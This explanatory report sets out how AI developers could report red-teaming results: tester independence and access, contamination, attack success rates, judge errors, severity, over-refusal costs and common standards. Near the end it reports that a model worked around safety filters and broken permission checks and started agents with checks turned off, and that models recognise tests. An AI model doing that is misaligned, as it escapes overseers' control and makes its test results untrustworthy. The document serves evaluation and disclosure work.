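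An outside tester isn't necessarily independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. The developer of Beam, for example, commissioned its outside tester. A commissioned tester has a reason to stay on good terms with its client, even if its work is excellent. The developer disclosed the arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account.

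In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on the findings. It also asks evaluators to be open about their methods, access and the terms of the work. A company could report its compliance with each condition in one line.

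An evaluator can have financial ties to a developer without being paid a fee. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes how one non-profit evaluator handles such ties. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. If Transluce tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic could accurately report that it had not paid for the test, but an investor would also want to know about its employees' donations.

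Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, a checklist for independent evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum behind the checklist, which dates from December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the checklist full of loopholes. The employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so it excludes people who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract or have a job offer. In one assessment of Anthropic before its share offering, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer under simultaneous employment was still "No".

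Another problem is that a competitor of the company being tested may have a stake in the assessor. Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if it still exists, but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

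AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, so a conscientious evaluator could report all of this anyway. But people answer specific questions more carefully, and there is a simple remedy for Bak-Coleman's main complaint. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. A company could ask its testers the same question, add one about job offers, and publish the answers without naming anyone.

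Testers' hopes of future work are harder to deal with. A tester who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model, and no disclosure form can remove that worry. A company can reduce it by hiring testers for several years at a time or by letting someone else choose them. It should also tell readers whether testers may publish their own account. Vetted participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Kahn. There are good security reasons for this, but readers then see only what the company or Gray Swan chooses to release.

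### What the testers could see

Testers' level of access affects both how many weaknesses they can find and how realistic the test is. Testers with only the chat window have the same access as an ordinary customer. An application programming interface (API) lets their software send thousands of requests. Some testers can also attack the model without its outer safeguards. The deepest access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers it runs on.

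The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, says that API access alone is not enough to find some of the most serious risks. It was commenting on draft EU rules that would let the European Commission's evaluators examine model weights and hosting infrastructure, with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Few outside testers get close to that much access, and many also have little time.

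A company that gives its testers generous access will usually report more successful attacks than one that doesn't, so readers who ignore access will judge the more open company too harshly. In the competition with 464 testers, participants could read the whole conversation before they planted their instructions and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker rarely knows that much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, though only for single-step attacks, because participants couldn't adjust an attack midway through a conversation.

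### Where the attacks came from

Test attacks can come from people, programs or records of real incidents. People are better at noticing something odd and following it up. Programs are cheap to run and can repeat the same test on every new version. Attacks from real incidents are ones somebody has tried, but they cover only what attackers have already thought of and the company has noticed.

The categories overlap. Beam's automated attacker, for instance, made 200 attempts per scenario, but it had learned partly from attacks that people wrote. A company that reports "80% automated" should add whether the software generated new attacks, adapted existing ones as it went along, or only replayed a fixed list.

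Replaying a fixed list of attacks is the least demanding of these. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks with preset goals and attacks that don't adapt give a false sense of security. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A fixed list is still useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned.

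### Attacks the developer has already seen

Anyone can obtain the attacks in a public test set, whereas a held-out set contains attacks the developer has never seen. Public sets let outsiders repeat a company's test, but a developer can train its model to resist those particular attacks, or they can end up by accident in the text the model learns from. Either way, the score improves more than the product does, a problem known as contamination.

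Suppose the payment company tests its agent with 1,000 attacks, of which 900 come from a public set that its engineers used in training and 100 are new. One per cent of the old attacks and 20% of the new ones succeed, so the company reports 29 successes, a rate of 2.9%. A thief with a new idea would succeed closer to one time in five. The company could lower the overall rate to 1.2% by adding 9,000 more old attacks.

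Developers often have a good reason to see the attacks. After the competition with 464 testers, the organisers gave each participating developer the full attack data on its own models so that it could improve them, but published only 95 of the successful attacks. Participants wrote the attacks, but staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios, so these companies may have known what the test would involve. If one of the developers reran the same attacks a year later, a better score would show that its repairs had worked but would be weak evidence about anything else.

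Held-out sets avoid much of this. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* sets out a plan for a private leaderboard with 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge, for similar reasons. But held-out sets become less private with use, because testers normally have to send the attacks through the developer's own computers, and the developer may keep a record of them. Separately, a model may recognise that it is in a test even if it has never seen the attacks.

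Organisers can keep writing new attacks instead. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. But a change in the results could then come from the scenarios as well as the models. A company can avoid this problem by using both old and new attacks each time and reporting the two results separately. In the example above, it would publish 1% and 20%, with the number of attacks beside each.

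### A checklist of fields

A small company such as the shop could publish only the essential fields, most of which its testers will have recorded anyway. The useful fields matter more for a company whose main product is an AI model.

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version tested, with its tools and safeguards | Essential | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
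| Number of attempts on that product, and what counts as one | Essential | Counting chats instead of submissions can change the total fourfold |
| Number and types of attack goals | Essential | Software can multiply attempts without trying anything new |
| Hours of expert work, and who counts as an expert | Essential | Hours are the hardest measure of effort to inflate |
| Share of products tested, weighted by use | Essential | The untested product may be the one most customers use |
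| Date of the last test, and significant changes since then | Essential | A recent test may have missed the newest feature |
| Share of significant changes followed by a retest | Essential | Fixed test dates can leave a new weakness open for months |
| Who tested, who chose them and who paid | Essential | Testers may depend on the company for their next contract |
| Testers' level of access | Essential | Generous access tends to raise the number of successful attacks |
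| Share of attacks the developer had seen before, with separate results | Essential | Training on known attacks can hide a high success rate on new ones |
| Number of testers, and the share of attempts by the ten most active | Useful | A few people often produce most of the findings |
| Spending, or tries per goal for automated attacks | Useful | Readers can compare the effort with what an attacker might invest |
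| Share of attempts in each main language | Useful; essential for a company with many customers in other languages | Most testing is in English |
| Tests per release, and the planned schedule | Useful | Readers can see whether the company kept to its plan |
| Testers' ties to the developer and its competitors over four years, including job offers | Useful; essential if the company calls the test independent | A question about current jobs alone misses most conflicts |
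| Share of attacks from people, programs and real incidents | Useful | Replaying a fixed list is much easier to withstand than a person who adapts |
| Whether testers may publish their own account | Useful | Otherwise readers depend on the company's version |

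## Reporting what the testing found: success rates, severity and repairs

Suppose the payment agent's testers made 5,000 attempts and diverted a payment in 100 of them. The company could report a success rate of 2%, but the same records might also give a rate of 10% or 80%, depending on which payments the testers diverted and how the company counts them.

### Attempts, goals and tries

The testers had 50 goals, each a particular payment they wanted to divert, and tried each goal 100 times. Three rates follow from their records:

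- **Success per attempt** is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.
- **Success per goal** is the number of goals the testers reached at least once divided by the number of all goals.
- **Success within *k* attempts** is the share of goals the testers reached at least once in their first *k* tries.

If testers make 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and 100 attempts succeed in total, the success rate per attempt is 2%. The success rate per goal is 10% if all the successes came from five easy goals, but 80% if they came from 40 goals. Testers would probably reach more goals with another 100 attempts at each, so a rate per goal means little unless the company states the number of attempts. In published research on jailbreaks, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded, according to *Comparison requires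 valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Which success rate matters more depends on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that one email with hidden instructions can go to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that reads the email faces a single attempt, so the success rate per attempt estimates what share of those agents the attack will compromise. A thief who wants one particular company's money can keep trying, so the success rate within *k* attempts describes that threat better.

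### What repeated tries add

If every try succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

**Success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

Under the formula, a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to 98% over 392 attempts, but real success rates rise more slowly. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for several models on a Gray Swan benchmark, measured after one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares the values from the company's chart, as reported in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), with the formula's predictions.

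| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |

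The formula overshoots because it uses the average success rate, which gives too high an answer whenever some goals are harder than others. Suppose half the goals are impossible and attempts at the other half succeed 9.4% of the time. The average is still 4.7%, but the success rate within ten attempts is only 31%, and it can never pass 50% however long the testers continue.

Attackers who learn from their failures raise their success rate over repeated attempts, because their later tries are better than their first. Against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, an automated attacker of this kind succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 0.3% chance, at least one of the 200 would have succeeded 45% of the time, so even in this case the differences in difficulty between goals seem to have outweighed the learning.

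A single-try success rate therefore doesn't tell readers how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. GPT-5.1's single-try rate was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5, but its rate after 100 tries was only 1.4 times as high. A company that publishes only its single-try rate may look further ahead of its competitors than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they ran one older model under 49 different settings. The single-try rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but success within 49 tries was much higher under some settings than others. Reporting rates at one, ten and 100 tries would let readers see how success changes with repeated attempts.

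These rates are also higher than an ordinary attack would achieve, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. Newer models have lower rates on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with attack success after 15 attempts at 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is probably real progress from the 63% rate in 2025, but the amount is unknown because the attacks and the number of attempts both changed.

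### How much could be luck

A second team with the same skill and budget would get a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, it is approximately:

***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

For 100 successes in 5,000 attempts, that gives an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%. This is too narrow for the payment agent, because the 100 tries at each goal are not independent. If all the successes came from five of the 50 goals, a different set of 50 could easily have included two such goals, or nine. The share of goals achieved at least once is then 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 22%. A company should base its interval on the number of goals whenever tries at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

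When no attack succeeds, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3 ÷ *n*. No successes in 300 attempts are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

The Decoder reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 web browser test scenarios. By the same rule, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers from Fable 5.1 to none of 100 harmful questions and to two of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The upper limit is 3% for the harmful questions, and the interval for the dual-use questions is 0.2% to 7%.

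A reported success rate of 0% can rest on very few test scenarios. Anthropic reported 0% success after 200 attempts when Opus 4.5 used a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting). Every other 200-attempt figure in the same set (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), a difference of one scenario in 14.

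Anthropic said at the time that it would develop stronger attacks for this setting. VentureBeat reports that for the next version, Opus 4.6, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The new model may have been more vulnerable to attack, but the attacks may also have been better, and an investor who saw only the two headline figures could not tell.

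### When the judge is wrong

Somebody has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In large tests this judge is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures it correctly counts as failures. The observed rate mixes real successes with false alarms:

**Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

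Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity marks 3% of attempts as successful, the true success rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 attempts, about 114 would really succeed. The judge would correctly mark 102 of these as successful and wrongly mark 198 failed attempts as successful, so about two-thirds of the reported successes would be errors.

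When successes are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 97.5%, the true rate would be about 0.6%, and at 97% it would be zero. To measure a specificity near 98% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 failed attempts. Reviewing the 300 attempts that the judge counted as successes and removing the false alarms would take less work, and would leave only the missed successes to estimate.

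False alarms become more likely when a test allows many attempts. If a judge has 98% specificity and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of marking at least one of 100 failed attempts as a success. A company that reports success within 100 attempts without human review may largely be reporting its judge's errors.

The judge can also make different kinds of mistakes on different products. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the attempts on each. Because its mistakes differ, the observed success rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. They also cite a case in which judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each product.

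Anthropic says the judge it used in its browser tests of Opus 4.5 caught nearly every successful attack but may have counted some failed ones as successes. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which is the better kind of error for a company reporting on itself. They still aren't safe to compare with rates from someone else's judge.

### When two rates can't be compared

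Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often compare rates that measure different things, as if someone compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one. For a fair comparison, they say, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

Researchers re-examined a study in which a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, while the older one had a single try at the end. The researchers then tested repeated tries without any attack method, using a different set of requests and an older model. Unaltered requests succeeded within 50 tries 83% of the time. The best of 17 published attack methods had succeeded 88% of the time on that model, though a different judge scored the responses.

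Goals can differ just as much. A well-known set of 160 supposedly harmful requests had success rates of 31% to 52% on the first try, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. A company that tests with such requests will look careless because its model answers ordinary questions.

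The success rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the product. *The attacker moves second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, describes attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, their success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Two tests can even measure different products under one name. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In some cases, Fable's safeguards pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic counts those answers in Fable's prompt-injection results because customers would receive them too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that every successful attack in those tests ran on the older model. The rate fairly describes the product but gives little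 information about the newer model by itself.

The instructions given to a model also affect how often it gives harmful answers. With no added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3% of plainly harmful requests. On Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions, the rate was 0.5%. A business that builds its own product on the model can't assume it will get the lower rate.

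Test conditions are easily lost when others repeat a figure. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* presents 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as Opus 4.5's success rates in coding, but they come from the general benchmark. The single-attempt rate in coding was 0.3%. A company can reduce such mistakes by putting the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards on the same line as the rate.

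The benchmark behind Anthropic's newer prompt-injection results has a similar problem. Gray Swan tested Claude models with their blocking filters on but without the safeguards made specifically for prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the public versions of other companies' models, with whatever safeguards those versions include. Anthropic also leaves out models that human testers attacked while Gray Swan was collecting the attacks, because those attacks are often tailored to the models they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer but removes some older models from the results.

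Tests have to change as attacks improve, but a company can keep its results comparable over time by running the new version on older models too. For its 2026 system card, Anthropic removed two tasks from an automated attack test, added seven and upgraded a grader that looks for cheating. It then ran the new version on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. If the old models can't be rerun, detailed logs of every attempt may let a company recalculate their results. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting a comparison afterwards is often impractical without such logs. In their own case study, the logged data was not enough, so they ran new experiments.

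They also accept that much red teaming should not produce a success rate. A reliable way to empty customers' accounts is worth reporting even if the testers found it by chance and never counted their failed attempts.

### How serious the successes were

In a success rate, diverting one $20 payment counts the same as taking over every customer's account. A company should therefore sort successful attacks into severity classes and publish the number in each. It should define the classes by consequence before testing starts. For the payment agent, a minor attack might reveal an invoice number, a serious one might divert one customer's payment, and a critical one might work on all customers without human help.

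Anthropic judges the severity of a jailbreak on four scales: how far it takes attackers beyond what they can already do, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A critical jailbreak would score high on the first two, take little effort to use and be easy to find. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

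The outcome of a test can depend heavily on who classifies it. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted use. Of the other ten, six did not give the testers a working attack, and four did so only with the help of a second, less capable model. The number of successes is therefore 11 if every reported break counts, ten if permitted use is excluded, four if the testers must end up with a working attack, and zero if the model must produce that attack without help.

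Anthropic's description is detailed enough for readers to choose among these numbers, which is more useful than any one of them. In another case, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. A company could publish its testers' classifications beside its own and explain any differences.

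### Hours to the first serious failure

Companies can also measure robustness by recording how long skilled people take to find a serious failure. This is easier to understand than a success rate because it gives some idea of the effort an attack would take. It also suits products that fail so rarely that measuring a rate would take thousands of attempts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems.

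When companies report how long attacks take, they must include the testers who never succeeded. Suppose five experts attack the payment agent. One succeeds after three hours, one after 11, and three give up after 40. The average for the two who succeeded is seven hours, but the median for all five is more than 40. The company should publish the median together with the number who never succeeded. Likewise, Trajectory Labs' result for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1, "more than 74 hours", is only a lower bound.

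The time needed to find a working attack depends on the testers' skill and access, so a 40-fold rise is most informative when the same team does the tests under the same conditions. The rise can also overstate the protection against real attackers, who may work in parallel and share what they find. Once someone publishes a working attack, the next person may need only minutes to repeat it.

### Open findings, repairs and retests

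A high success rate is less worrying if the company fixes what its testers find. Investors can judge that from a few figures:

- **Open findings** are confirmed weaknesses that the company had not repaired by the reporting date, sorted by severity.
- **Time to repair** is the median number of days from the confirmation of a weakness to a retest in which the old attack fails.
- **Success on retest** is the success rate after the repair, with the same effort as before and separate figures for old and new attacks.

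Time to repair can mislead in the same way as the experts' hours. Suppose the payment company confirmed 20 serious weaknesses and repaired 16 in a median of nine days. The other four are still open, the oldest for 210 days. If the company publishes only the median, it can look faster by leaving the hardest problems unrepaired. It should also report how many findings are open, how long the oldest has been open, and how many it closed by lowering their severity or accepting the risk.

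A company may have good reason to leave a finding open. Majumdar and colleagues write that organisations need not deal with every risk their testers identify. The shop with the voucher agent, for example, might sensibly ignore a trick that yields an extra 50 cents. But a serious finding that stays open for two reporting periods deserves an explanation.

Retests can show whether a repair worked. When Anthropic tested attacks on Opus 4.5 in a web browser, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, the drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could easily be chance, while the drop to 1.4% is far too large to be chance.

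The attacker in that test adapted to the product and had 100 attempts in each environment, so the improvement is better evidence than one measured by replaying old attacks. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker who made that many attempts would still have succeeded more often than not.

### The cost of refusing too much

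A payment agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of 0%. Any company can lower its rate by making its product refuse more requests, so it should also publish the share of legitimate requests that the product refuses.

Legitimate requests far outnumber attacks. The payment agent handles 10 million tasks a month and faces 100 attacks. A new filter that lowered the attack success rate from 2% to 1% would prevent one theft a month. If it also blocked 0.5% of honest invoices, it would hold up 50,000 payments. The company might still want the filter to stop a rare, very large theft, but investors should see both the attack success rate and the share of honest invoices blocked.

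Anthropic tested each model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 that were legitimate or had legitimate uses, repeating each request ten times. It reports results for both sets, measured without the models' extra safeguards.

| Model | Completed legitimate requests | Refused malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
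| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 but also failed more honest users. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while failing fewer honest users, so the trade-off isn't fixed. These differences are less certain than 610 tests per column would suggest, because each request was repeated ten times. If the repetitions usually gave the same result, the margin of error on Mythos 5.1's refusal rate is about seven percentage points rather than two.

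Filters outside the model can also make a product less useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Some of the requests they caught were presumably dangerous, so the 5% is not a rate of wrongful refusals. For Fable 5.1, paddo points to a coding benchmark on which the safeguards lowered the model's score by 5.1 points, although none of the tasks was about security. Investors can use a figure like this to judge how much of a product's ability its customers lose in exchange for safety.

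### Models that recognise a test

All these figures indicate how a product behaves in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. That is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested. The UK institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

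Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during Anthropic's own audits to check whether the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. It scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

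A calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose attacks succeed in 2% of tests, and the model recognises a share *q* of them as tests. In the worst case, all the failures come from the tests it doesn't recognise, so the failure rate in those tests is 2% ÷ (1 − *q*). If *q* is 43%, the rate is 3.5%, which would hardly change an investor's view. If *q* is 96%, the rate is 50%.

The truth is probably much less extreme. When Anthropic studied Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, it concluded that this awareness was not hiding bad behaviour to a significant degree. It also found and removed parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged earlier models to reason about being tested. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

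A company can reduce this problem by building tests from real tasks and by publishing separate success rates for tests that the model appeared to recognise and tests that it didn't. If the two rates are close, the model's awareness of being tested matters less. A lower rate in the recognised tests is a warning, though those tests may also be more artificial and so easier to withstand. The problem is smaller still for simple safeguards outside the model, such as a checkout that rejects every voucher above $10, because they work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them.

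### From the test to real use

Some failures are too rare for a test to find. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A test of 300 tasks would have only about a 3% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, but an agent that handles 10 million tasks a month would produce about 1,000 such failures in that time.

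Tests can also miss failures because they simulate the world poorly. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training against harm could run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. It scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, within the range for the company's higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, and the people the model was trying to influence were also simulated. A standard form should include an "inconclusive" option, or companies will have to report such results as passes or failures.

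In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In October 2026 it reported that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of unauthorised access to outside systems. Good audit results before a release are therefore weak evidence that such incidents will not happen afterwards.

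Even accurate test results soon go out of date because companies often release new versions of their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on 9 November, ten weeks after the previous versions.

Companies can add evidence from real use to their test results. The payment company could publish the number of confirmed attacks on its agent during the year, how many succeeded, and whether its testers had tried the same kind of attack beforehand. It should also state what share of tasks it monitors. If it examines one task in 1,000, a report of no confirmed attacks provides very little evidence about the other 999.

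## Making the figures comparable and having them checked

Two payment companies can both honestly report an attack success rate of 2% even if one company's agent is far easier to attack successfully than the other's. One company may have given its testers five tries at each goal and the other 200. Investors can compare the figures directly only if both companies tested under the same conditions. They also need some reason to believe the figures, which an auditor can help provide.

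### What a standard has to fix

| Condition | What goes wrong if companies choose their own | A possible rule for payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | One company imitates a customer with a chat window, another a fraudster with software | An outsider who can send invoices, has no account and can spend $5,000 |
| Attack goals | One company counts leaked invoice numbers, another only stolen payments | A published list of types of theft, with the same number of goals for each |
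| Attempt budget | The company that allows more tries usually reports more successes | Results after one, ten and 100 tries, with a limit on the messages in each try |
| Judge | A lenient judge lowers the rate | The same judging software for everyone, with its errors measured on each product |
| Version tested | A company tests safeguards that most customers don't have | The version most customers used on the reporting date |
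| Reporting date | The company that tests later faces newer attacks | Tests in the same month, with attacks collected up to the same day |
| Rounding | "0%" can mean no successes in 5,000 attempts, or 24 | The number of successes and attempts beside every percentage |

The limit on messages matters because an attack can be a single message or a long conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested models both ways. The gap between the two success rates reached 35 percentage points in one direction, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and 55 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro. Without a rule, a company could publish whichever result made its model look better.

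Companies also need to define their terms in the same way. According to MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, a forthcoming international standard treats a jailbreak as a prompt injection that comes from the user. Many developers reserve "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. A company that follows the new definition could include jailbreaks in its prompt-injection rate while a competitor leaves them out.

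No single set of rules can suit every product, so a standard would need separate lists of attackers' goals for different types of product. Stealing payments, for example, is an obvious goal when testing a payment agent but makes no sense for a companion chatbot. Investors should be wary of comparisons between product types.

### One common test or common reporting fields

The most direct way to match the conditions is to run the same test on every product. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four models this way in July 2026. It used software to combine known attack techniques and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

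FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. An investor can grasp a price more easily than a success rate, and the gap between $58 and $14,000 is too large for small differences in testing to explain.

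The prices apply only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI therefore calls the leaderboard a floor and says a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, so the ranking is partly out of date.

Developers can train their models to pass a common test once they know what is in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Testers can also plant distinctive text in the material, which may later reveal that a model was trained on it. A stronger protection is a secure computing environment in which the developer can't see the attacks and the tester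 can't copy the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Each company could instead choose its own tests and report them in common fields, such as the number of attempts, the testers' access and the date. A payment company could then test the feature a thief would try first, and change its attacks when thieves change theirs. But companies could also choose easy attacks, and their tests may not be comparable even when they report the same fields.

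Using both makes sense. Every company could complete the common fields for its own tests, and an outside body could run a smaller common test on products of the same type, with new attacks each year. Comparing the two results would also make each easier to interpret. If an agent does well in its company's tests and badly in the common one, the company's tests were probably too easy. If the reverse is true, the company may simply have hired good testers.

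### The existing candidates

MLCommons has come closest to a test that could become a standard. Its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark measures how often a model responds safely to ordinary prompts and how often it still does so under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A model whose rate of safe responses falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the current version, is a draft. It tested 39 models with 1,200 text prompts in 12 hazard categories. Under attack, 35 of the models received a lower grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. None scored better than "Good". Investors can't use these results to choose between companies because MLCommons withheld the models' names.

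The judge is also too unreliable. MLCommons gives it a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe responses that it misjudges, a model that never responded unsafely would have only about 70% of its responses judged safe, and a true gap of 20 points between two models would appear as about 11. MLCommons says the error rates make the benchmark unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. The draft also covers only single-message attacks in English.

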